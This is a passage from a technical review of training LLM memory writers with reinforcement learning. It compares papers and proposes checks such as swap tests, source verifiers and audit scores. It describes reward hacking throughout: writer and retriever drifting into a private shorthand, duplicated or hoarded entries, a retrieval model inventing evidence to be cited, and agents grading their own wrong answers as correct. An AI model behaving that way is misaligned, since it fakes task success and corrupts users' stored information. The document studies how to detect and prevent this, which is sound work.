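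Some invented numbers show what it takes to start this loop. Let q describe how far the retriever has moved, from 0 (it favours plain sentences) to 1 (it favours the code). A plain entry reaches the reader 95% of the time when the retriever favours plain sentences. A coded entry reaches it 97% of the time when the retriever favours the code, because short entries crowd each other less. Either kind reaches it only 60% of the time when the retriever favours the other. The expected rewards are

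coded: 0.60 + 0.37 × q

plain: 0.95 − 0.35 × q

The code increases reward only when q is above 0.49. With a frozen retriever at q = 0, a coded entry reduces reward by 0.35, so the writer stops using the code. A writer and retriever trained together from ordinary English start with the same barrier, so a sudden switch to code seems unlikely and gradual drift more plausible. The writer might drop an article, then a verb, then the year from a date, and the retriever could adapt to each change.

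A reader can adapt in the same way. It might learn that this writer leaves out the year for events in the current year. It would then interpret "Maya moved in June" correctly, but the entry would mislead another model that found it two years later.

### The transfer gap

A developer who keeps the old versions of both components can test for this by pairing each new component with the old version of the other. In the running example, suppose joint training raises the expected reward from 0.665 to 0.80. The other two scores in this table, also invented, come from these mixed pairs.

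| | Old retriever | New retriever |
|---|---|---|
| Old writer | 0.665 | 0.60 |
| New writer | 0.52 | 0.80 |

The transfer gap is the score that the new writer loses when it has to work with the old retriever:

transfer gap = S(new writer, new retriever) − S(new writer, old retriever) = 0.80 − 0.52 = 0.28

The new writer does worse than the old writer when both are paired with the old retriever. The improvement from 0.665 to 0.80 is therefore weak evidence that the entries got better.

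A transfer gap can also have an innocent cause, since the new retriever may simply be better at its job. Suppose the four scores were 0.665 for the old pair, 0.70 for the new writer with the old retriever, 0.77 for the old writer with the new retriever, and 0.81 for the new pair. The gap is 0.11, but the old writer gained 0.105 from the same change of retriever. Subtracting that gain leaves the part that appears only when the two new components work together:

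matched part = transfer gap − [S(old writer, new retriever) − S(old writer, old retriever)]

The matched part is 0.005 in this second case and 0.28 + 0.065 = 0.345 in the first. A large matched part shows dependence, but not necessarily gaming. It would also be large if the writer learned to add accurate search cues and the retriever learned to use them, so someone would have to read the entries to tell whether the writer was gaming the reward.

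### Private conventions between other trained agents

Researchers in emergent communication train agents to solve a task by exchanging messages, then examine the language that results. In *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog* (Kottur, Moura and colleagues, 2017), two agents asked and answered questions about simple objects. Most of the languages they invented earned near-perfect rewards, but people could not interpret them. Those agents started with no language, whereas a memory writer starts with fluent English.

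Agents that start out fluent can also drift from human language. Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017), in *Deal or No Deal?*, trained a negotiating model on human dialogues, then improved it by having it bargain with a copy of itself. When they updated both models, the dialogue diverged from human language, so they kept one fixed. Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019), in *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, trained one model to translate French into English and another to translate that English into German. When they trained the pair further on the success of the full French-to-German translation, the intermediate English drifted from ordinary English. Their best remedy combined a penalty for unlikely English with a check that tied each message to a picture.

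The English sentence in that chain resembles a memory entry, and the German translator resembles a reader that trains with the writer. But a translator uses each message immediately and needs all of it, while a retriever searches a memory bank much later to help answer unforeseen questions. The models were also much smaller than today's, and many memory systems keep the reader frozen. These experiments make it plausible that drift would occur when a memory writer and reader train together, but they don't show how often.

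### Models read their own notes best

Some mismatch between writer and reader exists before any joint training. *Rosetta Memory* (Yang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) had seven commercial and open models write notes for multi-step questions, then had each model answer from every model's notes. It tested all 49 writer-reader pairs on the same 34 questions per dataset. The notes could contain evidence but not the final answer.

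When the same model wrote and read the notes, F1 was 13.7 points higher on HotpotQA and 25.9 points higher on 2WikiMultihopQA, another set of multi-step questions, than when two different models did. The gap can't be due only to one strong model, because every model counts equally often as writer and as reader in both averages. A model may leave out of its notes what it finds obvious, and a reader with the same knowledge can fill that in. Yang and colleagues did not test this explanation, and their sample of 34 questions is small.

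A developer who swaps the reader should therefore expect performance to drop somewhat even with an ordinary writer. The drop suggests co-adaptation only if it is larger than the drop from the same swap before joint training.

Two other results from the paper are weaker than they look. Yang and colleagues gave one reader notes from two to seven different writers, and the share of HotpotQA questions on which the answers disagreed rose from 38.8% to 65.0%. But they count a question if any two answers differ, and each larger group includes the smaller one, so the share cannot fall except through random variation between runs. They also reworded a set of notes and found that answers still varied on 20.8% to 71.3% of questions, depending on the dataset. Their filter accepted rewordings that kept as little as a quarter of the key terms, so some of the variation may come from lost facts.

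### A swap test on a trained pair

The same paper comes close to running the two-by-two test. Yang and colleagues trained two small language models that sit between the large ones. A write operator turns each step's raw notes into a stored entry, and a read operator rewrites the stored entries for whichever model will answer. Both learn by imitating the attempts that led to the best final answers, so their training signal is downstream success. The researchers then removed one operator at a time. The table shows F1, and the last two columns are calculated from their results.

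| Dataset | Neither operator | Write operator only | Read operator only | Both | Transfer gap | Matched part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 53.1 | 60.4 | 45.5 | 65.8 | 5.4 | 13.0 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 41.3 | 49.0 | 47.9 | 61.0 | 12.0 | 5.4 |
| MuSiQue | 21.5 | 27.2 | 25.1 | 34.2 | 7.0 | 3.4 |

The write operator raised the score on all three datasets even without the read operator, by 5.7 to 7.7 points. Its entries were more useful even to models that read them unaltered, the opposite of what happened with the new writer in the invented table. The read operator did come to depend on the write operator. On HotpotQA, using it on raw notes gave a score 7.6 points lower than using neither operator.

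The test sets contain only 159, 67 and 62 questions, so the smaller matched parts could be noise. If Yang and colleagues retrained the remaining operator for each comparison, the table would understate the dependence. Their writer also sees the question before it writes, which makes its task easier than writing for later sessions. Still, the results come from a trained memory writer, and most of the dependence they show is on the reading side.

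### CoEvo-Mem: taking turns

Some developers train two components in turns, holding one fixed while the other learns. *CoEvo-Mem* (Ye, Xu and colleagues, 2026) does this with a retrieval policy and a memory graph, changing only one of them during any full pass through the training data. The alternation is meant to keep training stable, because the retrieval policy decides which memories the system uses and therefore which ones receive feedback, and that feedback changes what the system retrieves next. If both changed at once, each would be adapting to the other while it was still changing. On LoCoMo's free-form questions, the schedule has 15 passes and begins and ends with the retrieval policy.

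The retrieval policy has little room to learn a private code because it is a small network that sets the balance between keyword search and search by meaning. A frozen language model suggests a balance, and the network learns a correction that starts at zero. A frozen model writes the memory entries from a fixed prompt, and training adjusts the links between entries and an estimate of each entry's usefulness. If an entry almost always accompanies failures, a frozen model may rewrite its search description and keywords, but not its content. The answering model is also frozen.

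The learned values have a limited influence on the ranking. Apart from the relevance scores, an entry's score contains the term

0.15 / (60 + rank by value)

while the relevance scores together contribute at most 1/61. Moving an entry from fiftieth place to first by value adds 0.0011, about as much as moving it from fifth place to first by relevance. The values can decide close calls but can't lift an irrelevant entry far.

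With the same amount of training, alternating between the two components beat updating them together by an average of 1.92 points over seven settings, and beat training one and then the other by 3.33 points. The differences in individual settings are small. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, alternating beat updating both together by 1.66 points, which is less than one of the 40 test questions. But alternating led in all seven settings, so the overall pattern is less likely to be due to chance.

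These scores measure how well the finished pair works together, and alternation could improve the fit between two components that depend on each other. Testing this would require running the final retrieval policy on an early memory graph and the early policy on the final graph. Ye and colleagues report neither combination.

Replacing the 7-billion-parameter Qwen answering model with GPT-4, without retraining, raised accuracy from 71% to 89% on a multiple-choice version of LoCoMo and from 64% to 82% on one of LongMemEval. A different model can clearly read the retrieved memories. But the memory graph did not learn in this test, and there is no GPT-4 result with an untrained retrieval policy, so the rise may mostly reflect a stronger answering model.

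CoEvo-Mem used different judges for training and evaluation on LoCoMo's free-form questions, a precaution that applies to any memory writer. GPT-4o-mini judged the answers during training and DeepSeek-V4-Pro judged them for the reported results, so the system could not raise its final score by fitting the training judge's biases.

### MemCoRL: notes written to be cited

*MemCoRL* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) alternates between two language models. The retrieval model reads a long dialogue and a question, and writes short notes of evidence. The answering model works only from those notes. The retrieval model's task resembles a memory writer's because it writes text for another model and is rewarded for the result, though neither model decides what to store for future sessions.

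In the first stage, a frozen answering model answers the question and marks which notes it used, and each cited note earns a reward of 1. This citation reward rose almost to its maximum in the first round. When training continued on citations alone, the retrieval model began to invent evidence, and the answering model used it and answered incorrectly. Liu and colleagues call this severe reward hacking.

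In the incident, the retrieval model exploited a weakness in the answering model, which relied on convincing notes whether or not they were true. This was not co-adaptation, since the answering model's weights were frozen during that stage. A memory writer could exploit a frozen reader in the same way if its reward depended on the reader citing its entries.

To correct this, Liu and colleagues added a reward for the right answer once the citation reward had levelled off:

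reward = 0.6 × cited + 0.4 × answer correct

An invented note that is cited and causes a wrong answer still earns 0.6, more than the 0.4 for an accurate note that goes uncited when the answer is right. This matters less if nearly every note is already cited, because the 0.6 is then the same for the whole group of attempts and cancels out of the advantage, so only the answer separates good attempts from bad ones. Scores improved with the added reward, but Liu and colleagues do not report how often the retrieval model still invented evidence.

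The second stage freezes the retrieval model and trains the answering model. GPT-4o scores the answers for correctness and completeness, and a smaller part of the reward measures overlap with the reference wording. The two stages then repeat. The 14-billion-parameter version averaged 73.6 across four types of LoCoMo question when graded by a judging model, compared with 61.7 for Mem0. Comparisons by question type are less reliable, because Ye and colleagues list three of the same Mem0 scores under different types.

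The ablations come close to a swap test after the first round. On LoCoMo, training only the retrieval model improved the judged score by an average of 47% over the untrained pair, training only the answering model improved it by 41%, and one round of training both improved it by 80%. The separate gains add up to 88%, slightly more than the joint gain, so there is no sign of a private convention between the two models. The comparison is not exact, because the answering model that trained alone learned from the untrained retrieval model's notes. A convention would also be more likely to form in later rounds, when the retrieval model trains with an answering model that has already learned from its notes. Liu and colleagues do not test for this by pairing the final retrieval model with the original answering model.

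### The case for freezing the reader and judge

Fei and colleagues train only the Hy-Memory writer, so that improvements in reading aren't mistaken for improvements in memory. Freezing the reader also keeps the writer and reader from developing a private code. The reader can't learn new abbreviations, so the writer gets no reward for using one the reader doesn't already understand.

One feedback loop remains because the writer sees some of its own earlier entries whenever it updates the bank, and the best of eight banks carries over to the next stretch of conversation. The writer could develop notes that only it understands, but the frozen reader limits this because it has to answer from the same entries.

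Memory-R1 trains its writer with a reward that passes through a frozen reader. Yan and colleagues explain that they trained the two models separately to keep training stable when rewards are rare, and they describe joint training as future work. Fei and colleagues' comparison of earlier systems is therefore wrong about how the writer trains when it states that Memory-R1's "writer is confounded with the learned reader".

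The criticism is fair for the headline score, which drops by about 15 points with an untrained reader. Separating the effect of general reading skill from that of dependence on the trained writer would require testing the trained reader on an untrained writer's bank. Yan and colleagues ran a similar test using a bank built by GPT-4o-mini, a stronger writer. Training the reader added 15.76 points to the judged score with that bank and 5.05 with the one built by the smaller Llama writer. If the same trained reader was used with both banks, this is evidence against a private format, because the reader gained more from entries written by a model it wasn't trained with.

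Fei and colleagues' best evidence that their writer transfers is a test on EverMemOS, a memory framework they kept out of training. EverMemOS has its own prompts, storage and search, so the test changes everything around the writer except the reader and judge. Hy-Memory's writer scored 56.89, compared with 54.04 for Claude Opus 5 and 55.47 for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

The gain over the model that Fei and colleagues started from is more informative, because it isolates the effect of training.

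| Framework | In training? | Starting model | Trained writer | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mem0 | Yes | 40.20 | 54.02 | 13.82 |
| Hy-Memory | Yes | 50.39 | 60.55 | 10.16 |
| MemOS | Yes | 49.05 | 50.51 | 1.46 |
| EverMemOS | No | 50.98 | 56.89 | 5.91 |

The average gain on the three training frameworks was 8.48 points, so about 70% of it carried over to EverMemOS. A writer that had only learned the quirks of its training frameworks would have gained little or nothing there.

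The results call for caution because Fei and colleagues tested on a fixed 20% of each benchmark, did not repeat the training with different random seeds, and held out only one framework. They say that most of the gain on EverMemOS comes from two of the six benchmarks, one about travel and one about code, where scores rose by 10.65 and 13.66 points. If these figures are relative to Opus 5, the writer must have trailed Opus 5 by almost two points on average across the other four. The evaluation used the same answering model for every writer, so it doesn't show whether a different reader would do as well with the entries.

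### When fitting each other is the goal

Supporters of joint training can reply that adaptation is its purpose. Ye and colleagues argue that improving one component while its partner stays fixed leaves the two mismatched. Lei and colleagues adapted their retriever because a standard one had trouble finding their terse entries, and this solved the problem. If a company runs one writer with one retriever and one reader, its users benefit from the components' combined performance and never encounter the swapped pairs.

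This is a good argument as long as the components stay together, but a memory bank usually outlasts them. A company may replace its reader several times a year and still keep a user's entries from the first month. If those entries use a shorthand, the company has to train each new reader to understand it or, if it kept the original conversations, rewrite the bank from them.

Repairs may be quick in some cases. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MemAdapter*, connect a single retrieval model to several kinds of memory, including text, model weights and internal vectors. They report that a retriever trained on one kind does much worse on another, and that a small alignment module corrects this after about 13 minutes of preparation and training on one GPU. The module learns from 2,500 examples in which the same information appears in both formats. A company would need such paired examples for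 its old and new formats, and it could make them only while it still had the old writer or the original text. The module would also not help a user who opens the memory page and finds "ANDREW>pets>dog=2".

Joint training is therefore reasonable when the developer reports the result as an improvement in the whole system, keeps the source text and stores entries that people can read. Yang and colleagues show one way to combine adaptation with readable storage. In their example, the stored entry lists two films, their directors and the directors' birth years. The read operator turns this entry into a table for one model and a chain of reasoning for another, while the entry remains in plain English.

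### Comparing the safeguards

The four main safeguards address different problems, and no single one covers them all.

| Safeguard | What it does | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Freezing the retriever, reader and judge | Prevents a partner from learning the writer's code | The writer can exploit the partner's fixed weaknesses |
| Alternating updates | Keeps one component still while the other learns | The pair can drift one phase at a time |
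| A pool of varied retrievers or readers | Makes a habit that suits only one of them costly | Habits that suit all of them survive |
| Swap test | Measures dependence after training | It does not change what the writer learns |

Freezing the retriever keeps its biases fixed, so over thousands of training steps the writer can learn that it overrates short, confident entries, just as MemCoRL's retrieval model learned that its frozen partner accepted invented evidence. A swap test also detects this, provided the substitute retriever doesn't share the bias.

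A pool of retrievers weakens both problems. With the invented numbers from the drifting pair, if one of six retrievers trains with the writer and comes to favour the code, a coded entry earns 0.66 and a plain one 0.89, so the writer keeps writing plainly. If three of the six favour the code, the coded entry earns 0.785, more than the plain one's 0.775. Most of the pool should therefore stay frozen.

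The writer also shouldn't know which retriever it will face, or it can learn a different habit for each. Hy-Memory's training across three frameworks works partly as a pool, but each framework supplies its own prompt, so the writer can tell them apart. Rosetta Memory deliberately gives its operators a description of each model. Without those descriptions, F1 on HotpotQA fell from 65.8 to 46.0, below the 53.1 achieved with plain accumulated notes. Training on six models had taught the operators to tailor notes to each model rather than write in one format that suited them all. Tailoring still transferred fairly well. When Yang and colleagues replaced up to all six models with ones absent from training, their method kept the highest F1 at every step on 2WikiMultihopQA and at most steps on MuSiQue.

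A good average across a pool of models can mask poor results for one of them. To counter this, Yang and colleagues sample a model more often when it gains less over the plain-notes baseline. The sampling probability is proportional to both e^(−1.2 × gain) and a term that favours variety. If rewards run from 0 to 1, a model that gains 0.05 is sampled about 1.3 times as often as one that gains 0.25. Even so, the worst score improved for only four of six readers on HotpotQA and three of six on 2WikiMultihopQA.

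Because GRPO calculates each attempt's advantage relative to the other attempts in its group, all attempts in a group should be scored with the same retriever. If each were paired with a different retriever, a weak entry with a good retriever could beat a strong entry with a poor one, and the writer would learn partly from chance.

A swap test requires fewer resources than a pool, since it needs only saved copies of the old components and one more component that the writer has never trained with. The developer builds one bank with the old writer and another with the new one, then runs the same questions through every pairing of bank and component. The test needs more questions than a single accuracy score does, because the matched part is calculated from four measurements. With 400 questions and accuracies near 70%, the standard error of the matched part is about 4.6 points if the four scores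 vary independently. Using the same questions in each pairing reduces the error, but a matched part of two or three points would still be hard to distinguish from zero.

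## Checks that catch more than one kind of gaming

A growth penalty, held-out question types and a swap test each target one or two behaviours. During training, though, a developer usually tracks only the share of later questions the system answers correctly, which can rise for reasons other than better notes.

If the selective writer's score rises from 0.665 to 0.70, it may have learned to cover slightly more questions, or it may have stored the same facts in three independent wordings so that the retriever almost never misses them. A wrong answer is just as ambiguous, and Fei and colleagues list omission, bad wording, confusion between old and new facts, retrieval failure and reader failure as possible causes.

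### Separating writing from retrieval

Yuan, Su and Yao (2026), in *Diagnosing Retrieval vs. Utilization Bottlenecks in LLM Agent Memory*, tried to separate these causes. They built three memory banks from the LoCoMo conversations and searched each in three ways, always passing five entries to the reader, GPT-5-mini. The table shows the percentage of 1,540 questions that a judging model marked correct.

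| What the bank stores | Embedding search | Keyword search | Both, then reranked by GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw dialogue, three turns per entry | 77.9 | 59.2 | 81.1 |
| Facts extracted by a model | 72.2 | 49.4 | 77.3 |
| One summary per session | 70.1 | 62.7 | 73.3 |

The paper concludes that retrieval matters most, because average accuracy varies by 20 points across retrieval methods, while the choice of what to store changes accuracy by only 3 to 8 points. But in its table, summaries beat extracted facts by 13.3 points with keyword search.

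A judging model then sorted the wrong answers by cause. Retrieval failures made up 11.4% to 46.3% of all questions, depending on the combination. In another 3.9% to 8.1%, the reader received a relevant entry and still answered incorrectly. Retrieval failures also include cases where the writer left the necessary detail out of the stored entries.

The raw dialogue omits nothing, so comparing the other formats with it gives a rough estimate of the writer's share of retrieval failures. With the best search method, retrieval still failed on 11.4% of questions for raw dialogue, 15.1% for extracted facts and 18.2% for summaries. The differences from raw dialogue, 3.7 and 6.8 points, suggest how much was lost in writing, although the search method may also rank the three kinds of text differently.

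In Yuan and colleagues' tests, changing only the search method raised the score of the bank of extracted facts from 49.4% to 77.3%, so a gain from training the writer and retriever together may come entirely from the retriever. Freezing the retriever removes that explanation, but the result still depends on which retriever the developer froze. Summaries scored 3.5 points higher than raw dialogue under keyword search and 7.8 points lower under embedding search. A writer trained with keyword search could therefore earn more reward by learning to summarise, but leave a bank that works worse with embedding search. The tests used prompted writers, one benchmark and one reader, and Yuan and colleagues caution that trained writers may behave differently.

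Another useful check measures how well a reader can answer from the memory alone. *AWM* (2026) trains agents that answer questions about long documents and must update their memory after every retrieval. An agent could satisfy that rule by writing a generic description of a page, leave out the fact it needed, and still answer correctly because the page was in view. *AWM* therefore also scores the memory with a frozen reader.

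### Credit for newly covered evidence

A check against the source asks whether the conversation supports an entry. In *All-in-One Memory*, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model searches a record of past events and writes notes for one question at a time, and a frozen model answers from the notes. The reward starts from the needed passages that no note has cited yet, E_miss. For a new note n at step t, the newly covered evidence is

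new(t) = E_miss(t) ∩ Src(n)

where Src(n) is the set of passages the note cites. Once one note cites the message about Andrew's dog Buddy, a second note citing it covers nothing new. The rule therefore gives no evidence credit for duplicates or for greetings.

It still credits a note that misstates the message it cites, as one of the paper's examples shows. The question asks what Caroline saw at an adoption council meeting, and the reference answer is that many people wanted to create loving homes for children in need. One attempt recorded this but added that she saw a sign for a new arrival, a detail from another event. Both notes cited the correct message, so the attempt scored 1.00 for both evidence recall and precision, the same as an attempt without the mistake.

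The researchers address this with a reward model that scores every action in an attempt. It first learns to reproduce the rule's scores, then trains on 358 cases in which DeepSeek-V4-Flash disagreed with the rule after reading the whole attempt, the reference answer and the annotated evidence. The trained model scored the muddled notes about Caroline below the clean ones. In another matched pair, notes that repeated one woman's taste for Bach and Mozart four times scored 0.55, while three notes that each contributed something different scored 0.95.

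A misstated note earns less but still earns something. The grading scheme gives each action 1 to 100 points, and a factual error or an unsupported citation typically puts a partly useful note between 40 and 59. Averaging then weakens the penalty. For example, with invented numbers, if an attempt contains four notes worth 95 points and one misstated note worth 50, the average for notes is 86 instead of 95. The program rescales this average to a range of 0 to 1 and averages it with the scores for searching and stopping, so the whole attempt loses only 0.03. Because the algorithm compares eight attempts at the same question, this small difference still counts, but a slightly better search could outweigh it.

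On LoCoMo, the full system reached an F1 of 61.0, compared with 58.8 when the reward model had learned only from the rule. The paper also reports that training raised the correlation between the reward model's scores and evidence recall from 0.877 to 0.958. This is weaker support than it seems, because evidence recall counts citations, so a model that ignored the notes' claims could achieve the same correlation. The matched pairs are better evidence, but there are only four.

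### Inspecting each change to the memory

*TRUSTMEM* needs no annotated evidence. After each chunk of input, a frozen language model reads the chunk, the writer's edits and the entries those edits touched, then returns a score from 0 to 1. The score is based on coverage (whether the memory now holds the important information in the chunk), preservation (whether valid older entries survived) and faithfulness (whether the chunk or the earlier memory supports the new text).

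The paper gives an example of an error this check should catch. A passage says that none of the mosaics in a church survived and that a Russian abbot later left a description. Another trained memory system, MEM1, recorded that the abbot described the mosaics as lively. A verifier can notice this error even if no later question mentions the abbot.

The verifier's score enters the training reward with a weight of 0.1, next to terms for correct answers, executable edits, brevity and specific content. The program also takes the best- and worst-scored of eight edits to the same memory and, if their scores differ by more than 0.15, trains the writer to prefer the higher-scored one. The researchers added this ranking because they expected the verifier to order edits more reliably than it assigns absolute scores.

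On the 463 validation examples from Mem-α, *TRUSTMEM* scored 66.3 and Mem-α scored 61.9. Removing the verifier's reward lowered *TRUSTMEM*'s score to 58.7, and using the verifier's scores only as a reward, without the ranking, gave 60.3. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from the ranking. The run without the verifier's reward also did worse than Mem-α, which is trained on a similar reward, so a difference of a few points between single runs may be partly noise. On MemoryAgentBench, which supplied no training data, the full system scored 65.7 and Mem-α scored 59.2.

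The researchers then measured errors in the memory directly. GPT-4o-mini judged individual changes and found major omissions in 8.08% of them, corrupted facts in 0.14% and invented facts in 0.01%. They describe these as reductions of 40%, 79% and 50% from the best competing system in each category. The 50% reduction is a fall from about 0.02% to 0.01%, which could be a handful of changes. The judge's three categories also closely match the three questions used by the verifier during training, so a writer that had learned to pass those checks would do well here.

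HaluMem, a separate benchmark for invented and missing memories, provides a more independent test. *TRUSTMEM* extracted memories with an F1 of 69.45, compared with 57.31 for Mem0, but still missed 43% of the facts it should have stored. Its question-answering results are harder to interpret because the reported rates of correct (55.22%), hallucinated (6.07%) and omitted (12.46%) answers add up to only about 74%, while those for every competing system add up to about 100%. The low hallucination rate is weak evidence until someone accounts for the missing quarter.

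The verifier's instructions penalise missing and unsupported information but not trivial information, so a writer that faithfully stores every greeting passes. Only the brevity term, with a weight of 0.05, discourages this. The verifier may also miss contradictions, because it receives only the entries that the edits touched or retrieved. If the writer adds "Maya lives in York" and leaves "Maya lives in Leeds" unchanged, the verifier may never receive the older entry.

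The faithfulness test accepts a statement that the earlier memory supports, so a mistake that passes once can also justify later ones. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) found in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* that memories a model keeps rewriting help at first, then deteriorate, and can end up worse than no memory at all. They studied lessons drawn from past tasks rather than facts about a user. A developer can reduce the risk by keeping the original conversation and checking some old entries against it, instead of checking each edit only against the previous version.

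### A checker with different blind spots

A verifier can help only if it catches errors that the rest of the reward misses. Suppose that 30% of a writer's false entries lead to a rewarded answer and that the verifier passes 20% of false entries. Then 6% of false entries get past both checks if the two kinds of mistake are independent, but 20% do if every false entry the verifier passes also leads to a rewarded answer. Training makes this overlap more dangerous because it reinforces whatever gets past both. Wang and colleagues took this risk in Mem-α by using the same model, Qwen3-32B, to judge the entries and answer the questions.

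Asadolahi, Amini and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents*, measured such an overlap in agents that learn from their own past attempts. An agent stores each task with its answer and a grade it gives itself, then retrieves similar attempts as examples for new tasks. On factual questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 graded 31% of its own wrong answers as correct, compared with 41% for GPT-5.4 and 54% for GPT-5.4-mini. They call the result the Echo Gap. An inflated grade makes a wrong attempt look like a trusted example, so the agent copies it and may grade the copy just as generously.

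They then regraded a bank of 300 Haiku memories with other checkers and lowered the stored grades that each checker disputed. Before the correction, the stored grades correlated with the truth at 0.22.

| Checker | Correlation of its errors with the errors in the self-grades | Correlation of its scores with the truth | Correlation of stored grades with the truth after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
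| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.25 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| Average of three GPT-5.4 models | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| Check against retrieved evidence | 0.05 | 0.76 | 0.81 |

The stronger grader barely helped. When all three GPT-5.4 models agreed, they were right only 21% of the time. The questions were evidently very hard for these models, since only 15 of the 144 memories that Haiku had graded as correct were correct. Those figures imply that Haiku graded at least 45% of its wrong answers in this bank as correct, so the 31% reported elsewhere in the paper must come from a different set of memories.

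Asadolahi and colleagues also derive how much a checker can correct. Let b be the error in a self-grade, and write the checker's error as βb + η, where β is the part it shares with the self-grade and η is the rest, uncorrelated with b. The program moves each stored grade some fraction of the way towards the checker's score. With the best choice of that fraction, the variance of the error falls by

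(1 − β)² · Var(b)² / [ (1 − β)² · Var(b) + Var(η) ]

Suppose Var(b) is 1 and Var(η) is 0.5. A checker that shares no error with the self-grade (β = 0) removes 67% of the variance in b. A checker with β = 0.5 removes 33%, and one with β = 0.9 removes 2%. If β is 1, the checker removes none of it, however small its independent error.

The correlations in the table somewhat overstate the problem. Both errors are measured against the same truth, so even the errors of two independent graders would be positively correlated if both sometimes passed wrong answers and failed right ones. Also, the check against retrieved evidence is close to looking up the answer, which is rarely possible in deployment.

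A second experiment used weaker evidence, of a kind a deployed system would have. On BIRD, a benchmark of 1,534 questions that an agent answers by writing SQL queries, a program lowered the grade of a stored attempt in three cases: its query failed or gave inconsistent results, it returned nothing when the question expected an answer, or it searched for a name that did not appear in the question. About 90% of the flagged attempts were wrong, compared with about 46% of all attempts. The agent answered 52.4% of questions correctly without memory, 54.0% with self-graded memory and 56.9% with the corrected grades. Correcting the grades added 1.9 points in one run and 3.9 in the other, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

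None of these agents trained a memory writer, but the method suggests a check for one that takes little compute. A program could search the original conversation for every name and number in an entry. It would have flagged the Musée de l'Orangerie, which MemBuilder's writer added to a user's museum visit, and the numbers that Mem0 stored without any source. It would accept the overstatement "Maya lives in York now", because both names appear in the conversation. A language model that reads the conversation might catch that overstatement but miss a wrong digit, so running both checks makes sense.

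### Which check catches which behaviour

The table compares five checks with the five behaviours. "Added information" means rewarding an entry for information the bank doesn't already contain. Most of the reasons are inferred from how each check works, because nobody has tested all five on the same trained writer.

| Behaviour | Storage cost | Added information | Source check | Unseen questions | Swapped retriever or reader |
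|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoarding | Yes, surplus text costs reward, up to any cap | Partly, since small talk is also new | No, surplus entries can be true | No, a fuller bank answers more new questions | Partly, if the new component copes worse with clutter |
| Duplication | Yes, though a few short copies cost little | Yes for exact copies; a rewording may look new | No, every copy is true | Partly, if some questions need two facts | Partly, if the new retriever removes copies |
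| Query matching | No, an overconfident entry is often shorter | No, the entry may still record a new fact | Yes for overstated claims, no for irrelevant cues | Partly, since new wording breaks a narrow match | Yes, unless both retrievers share the bias |
| Fitting the training questions | No, leaving out untested facts saves space | Partly, if the estimate does not depend on questions | Yes, if it tests coverage as well as truth | Yes, if they include new kinds of question | No, a missing fact is missing for every reader |
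| Co-adaptation | No, a private code can be very short | No, a coded entry can carry new facts | Partly, if the verifier cannot read the code | No, the pair can still use its code | Yes, a new partner has not learned the code |

No single check in the table catches all five behaviours. Combining a storage cost, unseen questions and a swapped component covers them all, but could still miss an overstated entry that ranks well with every retriever tested, so a source check should be added. The storage cost works only if it influences training. The unseen questions and the swap can stay outside the reward, so that the writer isn't directly rewarded for passing them.

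### New targets and their weights

A model can learn to game any check that is part of its reward. The model in *All-in-One Memory* earned rising rewards for searching, note-taking and stopping, which could mean that it got better at these tasks or that it learned to match the reward model's preferences. Its answers to test questions also improved, so at least part of the gain was real. A memory writer trained against the *TRUSTMEM* verifier could learn to leave outdated entries unchanged.

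The verifier's weight of 0.1 is too small to offset the 0.24 that the overconfident entry about Maya's address gained over the cautious one, although the separate ranking would favor the cautious entry. If the address is only one of ten questions, the advantage shrinks to 0.024, and a drop of about 0.25 in the verifier's score cancels it. The right weight therefore depends on how many questions the developer asks about each conversation, and changing one without the other can let overconfident entries score higher again.

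### Evidence that nobody has labelled

Some checks also need information that a deployed assistant doesn't have. The reward model in *All-in-One Memory* is given the reference answer and the annotated evidence, which come with LoCoMo but not with real conversations. Even LoCoMo's labels are incomplete. On a question about how many children Melanie has, one attempt cited a trip to the beach with three children and another inferred two children from a campfire picture. Both scored zero for evidence because neither cited the annotated messages, though the first was much closer to the answer.

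Fei and colleagues avoid human labels by having a model write the questions from the conversation. The model is given the facts from the two preceding chunks so that it can tell what the current chunk adds. Giving it the full history used 33 times as many input tokens and made its facts vaguer. But with the shorter history, something the user repeats from ten chunks earlier will seem new. The *TRUSTMEM* verifier needs only the new chunk and the affected entries, so it can run after deployment, though each update requires a model call.

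### An audit score outside the reward

An audit score measures memory accuracy on a fixed sample of conversations and is never part of the reward. It can combine a human-written list of durable facts, a check of memory entries against the original text, and questions about facts that have changed. *AWM* considers a reward that scores each of the agent's findings separately, but rejects it because it would need more scoring calls, add noise and tie the method to one note format. The paper suggests source-grounding audits as a later evaluation, separate from the training reward.

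The developer should then track both scores together. Since they may start at different levels, it is more useful to compare their changes:

gap(t) = [R(t) − R(0)] − [A(t) − A(0)]

where R is the training reward and A the audit score at step t. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Training step | Reward | Audit score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.00 |
| 500 | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.02 |
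| 1,000 | 0.68 | 0.55 | 0.08 |
| 1,500 | 0.75 | 0.51 | 0.19 |

Both scores rise almost equally up to step 500. Between steps 1,000 and 1,500, the reward rises by 0.07 while the audit score falls by 0.04, the pattern gaming would produce.

A small audit can't establish such a drop. With 200 independently scored items, the standard error of the difference between two audit scores near 0.5 is about 0.05, which is larger than the drop. With 1,000 items, it is about 0.02. Scoring the same conversations at every step reduces the noise further.

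Like held-out questions, the audit becomes less reliable if developers keep using it to choose between versions. A second sample, scored only once, at the end, gives a less biased estimate. People should also read some of its entries, since a model that scores the audit may miss the same errors as the verifier used in training.
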